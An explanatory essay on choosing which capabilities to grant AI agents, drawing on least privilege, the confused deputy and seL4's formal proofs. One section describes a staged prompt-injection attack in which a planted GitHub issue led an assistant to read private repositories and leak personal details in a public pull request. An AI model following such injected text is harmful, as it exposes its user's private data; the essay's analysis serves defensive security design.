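# Choosing which capabilities an AI agent should be granted: principles and open problems

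## What does it mean to grant an AI agent a capability?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model pursues a task by operating other software. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a loop that starts when a person states a task in ordinary language. The model calls a tool such as a web browser, a compiler or an email search, reads the result and calls another, until it has finished. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A credential is a password, key or digital token that another system accepts as grounds for carrying out a request. A language model on its own only produces text, so what an agent can do to files, accounts and money depends on the tools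 and credentials that someone connects to the model.

Granting an agent a capability means giving it the power to perform certain operations on a certain object, such as reading one folder or sending mail from one account. The agent's owner, the person or organisation entitled to set its rules, has the right to decide what to grant. Owners often grant many capabilities at once. For example, coding agents commonly receive a whole project directory, as Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, and such a directory can hold passwords and confidential documents as well as code.

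Writers on AI also use "capability" for what a model is skilled enough to do, such as finding a bug or translating a contract. "Ability" is a better word for that, because a model can have skill without granted power, or granted power without skill. A model that knows a lot about databases can do nothing to one if it lacks the password, while a clumsy model with the administrator's password can wipe the same database by accident. Developers change abilities by training, which is slow and uncertain, whereas an owner can withdraw a capability by cancelling a token.

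### A coding assistant with a GitHub token

Parkinson and his co-authors use an example that shows how large a grant can be beside the task it serves. GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code in projects called repositories, some public and some private. Anyone may report a problem with a public repository by posting an "issue", and a programmer proposes a change by opening a "pull request". A coding assistant can work on GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions as tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to find and call tools.)

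Suppose the user connects the assistant with an older type of access token that has GitHub's broad "repo" scope. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the task needs only two read-only tools on that repository, by Parkinson and colleagues' count. The permissions that the task doesn't need are called over-privilege.

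GitHub also issues narrower tokens, and a read-only token for that repository would suit the summary. It would fail on the user's next request, to repair a broken build, because the repair involves writing code. This would be a case of under-privilege, in which the assistant lacks permissions that its task needs. The request after that may concern another repository.

### Tickets, lists and policies

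The vocabulary for such problems is older than AI agents. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966. They were designing the supervisor of a computer that ran many programs at once, and they wanted one mechanism for sharing, protection and the naming of objects. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that gives whoever presents it access to the object named on it. A GitHub token works rather like such a ticket, except that one token can cover many operations on many repositories.

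An access-control list records the same kind of decision, but it belongs to the object and names those who may use it. A repository's list might let Alice read and let Bob read and write. The list shows an administrator at once who can reach the repository, while a program's collection of tickets shows what that program can reach.

A policy states which subjects (people or programs) may do what to which objects. Christodorescu and colleagues work one out for a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-hosting site, that the work is done. The agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but it may touch nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, that policy no longer fits. The developer of an ordinary phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it, but nobody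 can write the exact list for an agent until the user has stated the task.

Enforcement is the mechanism that makes actions outside the policy impossible, or refuses them. For example, GitHub enforces a policy when its servers reject a write request made with a read-only token. An instruction telling the model not to write is weaker, because the model may fail to follow it. A model trained never to do something may also still do it, with a probability that varies with the input. Saltzer and Schroeder excluded safeguards that a user can deliberately bypass, because these help prevent mistakes but offer little protection. Two of their design principles describe sound enforcement. The system should check every access to every object, and it should refuse access unless someone has given permission.

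Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege concerns what the policy should allow. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For the issue summary, that means two read-only tools and one repository. The main reason is that a small set of privileges limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful second look. An owner can therefore grant more than the minimum, but should have a good reason for doing so.

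### Permission and authority

A list of what an agent may do directly can be a very poor guide to what it can cause. A permission is an operation that a program may perform directly on a resource. A program's authority is everything it can cause, directly or through other programs and people that act on its output. Suppose a program may only write to one file. If a maintenance script reads that file every night and executes the commands in it, the program's single permission gives it the authority to do anything the script can do.

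The right to change access rights has the same effect. Saltzer and Schroeder ask how one would find out whether someone named O'Hara could access file X. One has to check whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can alter that list, whether O'Hara can alter the rule about who may alter it, and so on upwards.

Authority can also be smaller than a diagram of permissions suggests. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) criticised analyses that looked only at the access graph, the map of which program holds a right to which object. Researchers had used such analyses to "prove" that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, including confinement and the revocation of a right already given. The graph leaves out how intermediary programs behave. Suppose an assistant has no direct access to a payroll database but can query a program that does, and that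 program returns only departmental averages. The graph shows a path from the assistant to every salary, but if the program works correctly, the assistant can learn only the averages.

An agent's authority usually exceeds its permissions. An assistant that may only post comments on issues can still influence a colleague who reads a comment and acts on it, or another agent that takes the comment as input. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent may also read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, with each step permitted. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as the operations on resources that it can cause the surrounding system to perform, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. They concede that nobody yet knows how to account for this reliably, because tools carry their own credentials and servers keep old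 tokens. Their definition covers only what the computer system does, so it leaves out what the colleague does after reading the comment.

A program is confined if it cannot affect, or pass information to, anything outside the bounds set for it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another firm's program on private data and wants to be sure that the data does not get back to the firm. Blocking unauthorised access to the customer's other files is not enough, because the program needs the private data to do its work. Lampson noted that the program could write the data to a file in the firm's own directory, encode a few bits in the bill, or vary how heavily it used the machine so that a concurrent program could read the message from the system's performance. He called routes of this last kind, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

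Lampson observed that a program would be confined if it never called any other program, but this rule is impractical. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if they were also confined or the customer trusted them. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. It is a trusted component, which means that the security argument must assume or separately prove that it behaves correctly, because the policy alone does not restrain it enough. Confining the coding assistant would mean that nothing from a private repository could reach an outsider by any route, including a pull request, the wording of a comment or the timing of the assistant's calls.

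### The confused deputy

On most computers, a program can use its user's permissions without specifying which of them a given request relies on. Security researchers call this ambient authority. For example, a word processor opened to edit one letter can usually open every file its user can, because the operating system checks the user's permissions and ignores what the program is for.

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how such an arrangement destroyed a company's billing records. Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it a licence to write to files there. The billing file was in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's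 debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

None of the obvious repairs worked. The compiler could not refuse all names in its own directory, since someone with proper access might legitimately want output there. Checking only for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command that let the compiler state whether it was using its own licence or its customer's rights, but they soon had applications with more than two sources of authority, which a choice between two could not cover. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties, with power from each, and had no way to keep those powers separate. The problem is called the confused deputy because a deputy with real authority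 of its own uses it on behalf of the wrong person.

Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, each of which both refers to a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for writing to it to give. The compiler would not need file names or rules about directories.

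### How a stranger's text directed the assistant

A language model reads its user's request and the material it fetches as one stream of text. Someone can therefore place instructions in material that an agent will read and get the agent to follow them, which is called prompt injection. Filtering out all instructions in fetched material would make agents much less useful. An agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, and an agent summarising one issue may rightly go on to a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the harmful cases from the useful ones by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

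In May 2025 two researchers at Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, showed how an assistant with a broad GitHub token could be made to leak private data. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes their demonstration account, which had one public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue on the public repository, as any stranger could. The issue, part of which Willison quotes in his note on the exploit, praised the project, regretted that its author was so little known, and asked for the README files in all the author's repositories to be read as material for a new passage. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, it added that the author did not care about privacy. The researchers, playing the user, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent found the planted issue, read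 the private repositories and opened a public pull request that disclosed details of the private projects, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

A company that sells protection against such attacks staged this one, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. By default, the desktop program asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs replies that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Newer models may well ignore that particular issue, but the assistant would still have a token that gives access to all of its user's private repositories.

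The attack did not depend on a fault in the GitHub server's code. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server worked on the user's account. The problem is the same as with Hardy's compiler, except that here a stranger chose the files and the agent opened them with the user's token. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a token limited to reading the one public repository would have prevented the leak.

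Anyone who grants capabilities to an agent therefore has to ask whether the system enforces its policy and whether that policy is a good one. For a few systems, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, enforcement can be proved mathematically. The system in the GitHub demonstration also enforced its policy, since the token permitted every operation the agent carried out. But the policy was bad, because it let an assistant read every private repository and write in public in order to summarise a list of issues. No test of the enforcement would have revealed that problem.

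## How does seL4 prove that a program stays within a policy?

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel, and its developers have proved mathematically that it keeps programs within policies of a certain form. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undo every other protection on the machine. Mainstream operating systems consist of tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a common estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults.

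A microkernel leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary program, such as device drivers, file systems and networking. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, which provide threads (running sequences of instructions), separate memory for different programs, messages between programs, interrupt handling and access control. This small size makes a proof feasible. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work.

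### How the kernel keeps capabilities

A program on seL4 can use a kernel object only through a capability for it. The kernel stores capabilities in its own protected memory, in objects called CNodes, so the program never holds them itself. Each thread has a linked set of CNodes that contains every capability it may use. To act on an object, the thread gives the kernel an address within that set, and the kernel looks up the capability there and checks that its rights cover the operation. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) explain in *seL4* that a program can make up an address but not a capability, and that the kernel rejects any address that doesn't lead to one. This gives seL4 the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

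Programs exchange messages through objects called endpoints. A capability for an endpoint can carry the right to send, to receive, or both. It can also carry a right called Grant, which lets the sender pass capabilities along with a message. The holder of a capability can copy it, derive a weaker one from it, or revoke the ones derived from it.

Capabilities also control memory. When the machine starts, the kernel gives one initial program capabilities to all free memory. Any program that later creates a thread or CNode has to supply the memory for it, so no program can exhaust the kernel's memory at the expense of the others. The initial program starts with complete authority over the machine and gives parts of that authority to the programs it sets up. The resulting distribution of capabilities determines what the kernel will permit from then on.

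### From machine code to a security property

seL4's developers wrote an abstract specification that describes precisely, in formal logic, how the kernel responds to every call. They proved that this specification has security properties such as integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (no program learns data without permission). They also proved that the kernel's C code implements the specification and, for some processors, that the machine code implements the C code. On those processors, the security properties therefore hold for the machine code.

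The relation between the levels is called refinement. A concrete system C refines an abstract system A if C can do only what A can do. Murray and colleagues write execution(A, s, w) for the set of observable states that A can reach from a starting state s by a sequence of steps w. Then C refines A if, for every s and every w,

execution(C, s, w) ⊆ execution(A, s, w).

The specification may allow several responses to a call, and C code that refines the specification may give any of them. If none of the allowed responses alters another program's memory, the code's response won't either.

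In 2009, the team finished the proof of functional correctness, which shows that the C code refines the specification. It rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and other common programming faults in the verified code. Separate tools compare the compiled machine code with the meaning that the proof gives to the C code, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. People wrote most of the proofs by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step, so an error in the logic is much less likely than a false assumption about the hardware.

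Functional correctness alone does not make a kernel secure because, as Heiser points out, a kernel can faithfully implement a bad specification. The seL4 Foundation similarly warns that a formal proof establishes what someone stated, which may differ from what they meant. The security properties therefore needed their own proofs. Murray and colleagues estimate that working with the specification rather than the C code reduced the effort of their proof by about a factor of ten.

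### A policy for a network switch

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that seL4 enforces integrity. Its running example is the Secure Access Controller, a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, which hold material of different secrecy levels. No information may pass between A and B. The terminal uses a data network, D, for its traffic and a control network, C, for requests to switch between A and B.

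Four components run inside the device. A timer and a small control interface do routine work. The router carries traffic between D and one of the secret networks, and it is an entire copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody could verify. When a user asks for the other network, the router manager shuts the router down, removes all its access, starts a fresh copy and connects it to the new network. Each copy of the router only ever has access to one secret network, so it cannot carry data from A to B.

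Once large components are running, a system like this can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, too many for anyone to judge one by one. Sewell and colleagues therefore describe the policy with a few labels. A map assigns each object in the kernel to a label. For example, the manager's threads, memory and CNodes all get the label RM. The policy is a graph whose nodes are labels and whose arrows are rights, or equivalently a set of triples. If the control interface (CTR) may send to an endpoint (EP) from which the manager may receive, the policy contains

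(CTR, Send, EP) and (RM, Receive, EP).

The 2011 proof uses seven rights. Send, Receive, Read and Write mean what their names suggest. Grant allows the transfer of capabilities, and Reset covers cancelling a pending message on an endpoint. All other powers count as Everything, which means complete control of the target. This overstates some powers but understates none. The developers have since divided the rights more finely, and *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) lists eleven, with Everything renamed Control.

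What a change in the system may look like depends on who made it. Each policy therefore comes with a subject, the label of the component that is running at the moment. The theorems apply only if the policy is well-formed for that subject, which requires four conditions:

- The subject has Everything over no other component: if (subject, Everything, y) is in the policy, then y = subject. A subject that controlled another component could make it act on the subject's behalf, and there would be no point in separating the two.
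- The subject has every right over itself: (subject, a, subject) is in the policy for every right a. A component may rearrange its own affairs as it likes.
- If s has Grant on an endpoint from which r can receive, then s and r have Everything over each other. A sender who places a capability in the receiver's store can later take it away again, which is a power over the receiver. A subject that exchanges capabilities with another component must therefore share a label with it.
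- If an interrupt can send a message to p, the subject can send to p as well. A device can raise an interrupt while any program is running, and the proof attributes the delivery to whichever program that is.

The conditions on Grant and interrupts are stricter than security requires. Sewell and colleagues say they could relax the Grant condition with a more complicated proof, but they knew of no use that justified the extra complexity.

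### Checking the kernel's state against the policy

A policy on paper restrains nobody unless it covers the rights that exist in the running kernel. Sewell and colleagues define a condition, pas-refined, that connects the two. They collect every right in the kernel's current state, replace each object by its label, and require that every resulting triple appear in the policy. Leaving out some details of interrupts and address spaces, the condition for a policy p and a state s is

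pas-refined(p, s) = p is well-formed for its subject, and labelled-rights(s) ⊆ p.

Every right in the state must also be in the policy, but the policy can allow more. For instance, it may let the timer write to a page of memory that the timer has no capability for yet.

Most rights in the state come from capabilities, but some do not, so someone who inspected only the list of capabilities would miss them. A thread waiting to finish sending a message has a right to send, because the kernel does not check the capability again when the message goes through. Page tables, which record what memory a program can see, give rights to that memory. A program that holds a capability also has a right over any object that stores a capability derived from it, because the program can revoke the derived one.

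The other definition, integrity(p, s, s′), means that the policy allows the subject to make every change between state s and state s′. The researchers give rules for each kind of object. An object may always stay the same, and the subject may change anything that has the subject's label. The registers of a thread with another label may change if the thread was waiting for a message on an endpoint the subject may send to, the message arrives in full, and the thread resumes. Other rules cover receiving, cancelled messages and changes to waiting lists.

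### The integrity and authority-confinement theorems

The integrity theorem concerns a single kernel call. Suppose the state fits the policy and the running thread belongs to the policy's subject. Then whatever the thread asks of the kernel, the kernel changes only what the policy lets that subject change. With s for the state before the call and s′ for the state after it,

pas-refined(p, s) → integrity(p, s, s′).

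The authority-confinement theorem has the same premises, but its conclusion is about rights. After the call, the policy still covers every right in the system:

pas-refined(p, s) → pas-refined(p, s′).

Programs can pass capabilities around, create objects and delete them, but none of this gives them authority beyond the policy. Authority confinement limits the spread of rights but does not cover leaks of information, so it is narrower than the confinement Lampson wanted for a program with private data. Both theorems assume that certain facts about the kernel's internal data hold when the call begins. The earlier proof of functional correctness showed that these facts hold at every entry to the kernel.

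A real program makes millions of kernel calls. Sewell and colleagues extend the result to a whole run by proving that integrity is transitive:

integrity(p, s₀, s₁) and integrity(p, s₁, s₂) → integrity(p, s₀, s₂).

Suppose a program makes two calls from a state s₀ that fits the policy, the first leading to state s₁ and the second to s₂. The integrity theorem covers the change from s₀ to s₁. Authority confinement guarantees that s₁ also fits the policy, so the integrity theorem covers the change from s₁ to s₂ as well. Because integrity is transitive, the two results combine into one about the change from s₀ to s₂. The same argument extends to any number of calls.

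The proof is manageable because the policy is fixed. The group had tried twice to show that seL4 follows the take-grant model, an older theory of how rights spread. Both attempts ran into trouble because one seL4 call performs several of that model's steps, and capabilities may have moved or disappeared between them. A policy that stays constant throughout the call avoids this problem.

Different components take turns on the processor, so the subject changes during a run. In many systems no component has Control over another, so the policy can be well-formed for all of them at once. Brecknell points out that the argument then applies to each successive component without further proof, so it is enough to check the initial state. This does not work when one component controls others, as in the Secure Access Controller.

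### The router and its manager

The policy of the Secure Access Controller is well-formed for the timer, the control interface and the router, so the theorems limit what each can change whenever it runs. An attacker who took over the router's copy of Linux could make any kernel calls but could neither write to the other secret network nor acquire a capability for it, and proving this doesn't require inspecting the Linux code.

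The policy is not well-formed for the router manager, because the manager can create, destroy and rewire routers, which gives it complete control over another component. It also has access to every network, so in s₂ it could connect the new router to both A and B. The kernel would allow this because the manager holds all the necessary capabilities. The manager is a trusted component, so someone has to verify its code separately. Sewell and colleagues plan to reason about that code directly to get an exact description of s₃, the state the manager leaves behind. If a suitable new policy fits s₃, the theorems apply again when the router runs.

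The main practical benefit of the theorem is that Linux, which is too large to verify, doesn't need verifying. Only the manager does, and it is small enough. The theorem also makes the manager easier to verify, because the verifier can assume that other components won't change the manager's memory. But in 2011 the argument for the whole device still lacked a proof that covered reading as well as writing, and a guarantee that the system starts in a state that fits the policy.

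### What a program can learn

Murray and colleagues supplied the missing proof about information flow in 2013. They considered a machine that the initial program has divided into partitions, each with its own programs, memory and kernel objects. A scheduler runs the partitions in a fixed order for fixed periods. They assumed that once set-up ends, all code outside the kernel is malicious and works together. The attackers know the code and configuration of the whole system, may try any instruction or kernel call, and want to read or infer the contents of a partition that the policy keeps secret from them. The proof also assumes that the machine is physically secure and has one processor.

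Partition i may send information to partition j if the access policy lets i affect anything that j can read, either directly or through the results of j's calls to the kernel. The scheduler can send information to every partition, since each can tell when it is running, but no partition can send information to the scheduler.

Permission to inform need not pass along a chain. A partition with medical records may send to a filter, and the filter may send to a public partition, while the records partition may not send to the public one directly. Security researchers call the corresponding property intransitive noninterference, and Murray and colleagues proved a variant of it called nonleakage. It compares two imaginary runs of the system. Let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions that may inform p, directly or through others, during the n steps after state s. In the example, the records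 partition counts as a source for the public one only if the filter runs after it. Nonleakage requires, for all reachable states s and t, every partition p and every n:

if s and t agree on sources(n, s, p) and on the scheduler's data, then after n steps p sees the same in both runs.

The two states may differ in any way outside those sources. Replacing every secret that the policy withholds from p does not change what p can observe. The property does not hide how many turns the other partitions have had, which the fixed schedule reveals anyway.

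The theorem holds if the starting state meets certain conditions. The kernel's internal data must be consistent, and the state must fit a policy that is well-formed for every component. All interrupts except the timer's must be off because the kernel does not stop one partition's interrupts from affecting another. Device drivers therefore have to poll their devices. The last condition closes a channel that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it is deleted, so a partition could delete its own capability and find out whether another partition still held one. To prevent this, the starting state must include a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, stored in a CNode that no partition can reach, so that no partition ever deletes the last one.

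Refinement also caused a difficulty, because where a specification leaves a choice open, the C code may make that choice based on a secret. The code would then leak the secret while still conforming to the specification. Murray and colleagues had to make the specification more definite wherever a program could observe the outcome of such a choice, and then repair the earlier proofs to match.

### What the proofs take for granted

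The information-flow proof does not cover timing. When a program reads memory, it changes what is in the processor's cache, and another program can detect the change by measuring how long its own reads take. A partition can also overrun its turn slightly by making a kernel call just before the switch. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973. System designers can narrow them by clearing the cache at each switch or dividing it between partitions, though this slows the system somewhat. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards a proof that covers these channels, but the proof was unfinished in June 2026.

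Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs hold only if no such device is present or none misbehaves. Some hardware can restrict a device's access to memory, but the verified configurations do not yet account for it. The seL4 developers also assume that the processor works as its manual describes. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover: about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, the management of caches, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Reviewers have checked these by hand.

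### Starting in the right state

The security theorems apply only if the system starts in a state that fits the policy, which the initial program has to set up. If that program mistakenly gives the router a capability for both secret networks, the state doesn't fit the intended policy, and the theorems don't guarantee that the system will enforce it.

seL4's developers use capDL, a language for describing which component holds which capabilities when the system starts. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a system initialiser reads the capDL description at boot, creates the objects and hands out the capabilities, and a proof shows that the result conforms to the description. For a system whose structure never changes, Brecknell recommends a build tool that generates the description and checks that the policy is well-formed for every component. The verified initialiser then sets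 up the system. If no component has Control over another, the policy holds from then on.

If a system can reorganise itself, someone must also prove that whenever a trusted component, such as the router manager, rearranges the components under it, the new arrangement fits a well-formed policy. With capDL, the designer also still has to choose the description.

### Effort and record

The verified kernel had 8,830 lines of C code in 2013. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving functional correctness took around 25 person-years. Heiser's figure of 11 excludes time spent on reusable frameworks. The integrity proof took much less work, at 10,500 lines and about 10 person-months, partly because the researchers did not have to examine what a component does to objects under its own label. The information-flow proof took 27,756 lines and about 51 person-months, 23 of which went into making the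 specification more definite. Developers have to maintain the proofs, which now total well over a million lines, as the kernel changes.

The seL4 Foundation says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the team finished the integrity proof. The Foundation promotes the kernel, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014 and the kernel has had more than a decade of use. By comparison, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a fault, present since version 4.0.0, that let a program crash the kernel in unverified versions for x86 processors.

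Verified versions of seL4 can still fail if an assumption behind the proofs is wrong. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a critical flaw in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors without virtualisation, including the verified ones. If a program requested cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use, the whole system crashed. The proofs had assumed that cache maintenance was correct, so the flaw does not contradict them. To exploit it, an attacker would have needed capabilities for rearranging memory. The two common frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components these capabilities, and this narrow policy protected their users from the flaw.

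The developers then audited the code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the problems that version 17.0.0 fixes.

### Which versions have which proofs

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, and that a system built on a verified kernel is not automatically verified either. Each proof applies to a particular processor type and group of settings. The table combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements, and a dash means that the Foundation lists no finished proof. The machine-code proof for RISC-V dates from May 2021, according to Heiser's *The seL4 Report* (2022).

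| Version | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | yes, since 2026 | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | – | – | – |

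The Foundation lists the verified initialiser only for the Sabre Lite board, so only that version has the full chain from the capDL description to the machine code. None of the proofs yet covers a kernel running on several processor cores. The x86 version, for the type of processor found in most servers, has a proof of functional correctness but none of integrity or confidentiality.

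## What does such a proof leave undecided?

A proof like seL4's shows that everything a system can do lies within its policy. Two further facts decide whether the policy is a good one. Everything it allows must be acceptable to the owner, and everything the task needs must be in it. Write B for the behaviours the system can reach, P for those the policy allows, A for those the owner would accept and N for those the task needs. The proof establishes

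B ⊆ P,

while a good policy also satisfies

N ⊆ P ⊆ A.

If P lies within A, then B does too, and the system never does anything unacceptable. Otherwise, the proof remains valid, but the system may do something unacceptable. In the GitHub demonstration, P included copying private files into a public pull request. If N contains something outside P, the task fails, however safe the policy is. A program that is permitted no actions satisfies B ⊆ P and P ⊆ A but is useless.

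In engineering, verification means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking the specification against what people need. A computer can check a proof of B ⊆ P because the developers have written both the system and the policy in formal logic. Owners rarely write down A or N, and an owner who did would still have to ask whether the written version was right.

The seL4 project warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean." In *What the Proof Implies*, its developers ask whether the kernel has zero bugs and answer, "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." The verified code does what its specification describes, but users may expect things that the specification leaves out. Checking for such gaps is a matter of validation, which the proof doesn't cover.

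### One label for everything

An extreme example shows how little a true theorem can guarantee. Suppose the designer of the Secure Access Controller gives every object in the system the same label, L, and allows L every right over itself:

p = {(L, a, L) : a is any right}.

This policy meets all four conditions for being well-formed. The subject is the only component, so it has Everything over no other. It has every right over itself. Any sender with Grant and any receiver both have the label L, and L has Everything over L, as the condition on Grant requires. Any interrupt that can send a message sends it to L, and L may send to L.

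Every right in the kernel's state becomes a triple (L, a, L), and the policy p contains all such triples, so any distribution of capabilities fits it. The integrity theorem guarantees that a running program will change only what the policy lets its label change, and this policy lets L change everything. The kernel still refuses a program that lacks the required capability. But a router with capabilities for both secret networks fits this policy as well as a router with only one, so the theorem no longer protects any component from any other.

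Real designs contain smaller versions of this policy, although no competent designer would choose the policy itself. In 2011 seL4 had a fast way for one program to call another and wait for the reply. According to Sewell and colleagues, it gave the caller so much authority over the other program that the two had to share a label, so designers could not use it between programs that distrusted each other. Brecknell describes a similar merging of labels for trusted components. To treat a component like the router manager as the subject, the designer extends its label to everything it controls. The theorem then limits the manager's effects on the rest of the system but not on the routers.

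### How a system with a valid proof can fail

The policy may be wrong, as it was for the GitHub assistant, and experts make such errors too. seL4's developers found a small number of access-control violations in the kernel's specification before they began the integrity proof. Sewell and colleagues attribute these to poorly examined rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities for threads. The developers removed those rights.

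A good policy does not help if someone sets up the system incorrectly, which is why the seL4 Foundation's chain of proofs includes a separate proof for the initialiser. Similarly, an agent's owner may decide on a read-only token for one repository and then paste in a broad token left over from another project.

A proof does not cover effects that its model leaves out. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes an example from seL4. When Murray's team finished the information-flow proof in November 2012, they warned that it might miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads, for example after a careless move to new hardware. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor type for which the team had already verified the kernel. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state used to coordinate access to memory, so one thread could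 conceivably signal to another through it. The proof contained no mistake, but its model of the processor omitted that state because the kernel never used it.

Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. Most proofs about software assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a row-hammer attack, a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. Devices that write directly to memory can also bypass the model, and the seL4 Foundation says that developers must formally verify the drivers for such devices for the kernel's proof to still hold. For an AI agent, the most important effects outside the model may be on people, such as a colleague who reads the agent's comment and acts on it.

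Finally, a trusted component may need more authority than is safe. The router manager has to reach both secret networks, and the permissions that let it switch between them also let it connect them to each other. If the policy can only list permissions, no choice of P satisfies N ⊆ P ⊆ A, because any list that allows the task also allows that connection. Sewell and his co-authors regard this as typical of trusted components. Many useful agents are in the same position. For example, an assistant that may send any email the user could send can also send one the user would never have approved.

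### Errors in verified software

Evidence on how often and where verified systems fail is limited. In the most detailed study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests that duplicated network packets, interrupted writes to disk and produced false system errors.

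| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk (the "shim layer") | 11 | A server discarded its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash could lose both |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, a tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check meant to test whether a photo was present tested the accompanying post instead, so it always passed |
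| The verified protocols | 0 | – |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the researchers spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included such bugs. They also found that mature unverified systems have many of them. The proofs seem to have prevented protocol bugs, and the errors that remained were in the proofs' assumptions. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. One of the nine also let a client hide extra commands inside the data of an ordinary request, because the server used spaces and line breaks to tell commands apart.

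The other specification bug, in IronFleet, most resembles the problem of choosing a policy. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and carrying out a payment twice is a serious mistake. IronFleet's code ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it part of the property they had set out to prove, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Both sides understood the proof, but they disagreed about what users of such a system would expect.

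Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to give an error rate, and the researchers concede that they may have missed faults in parts they examined less closely. The systems were also designed to keep data consistent rather than control access. But the IronFleet experiment suggests that a useful way to test any specification is to break the program on purpose and see whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically by disabling parts of a program. If the broken program still passes, the specification may lack a requirement.

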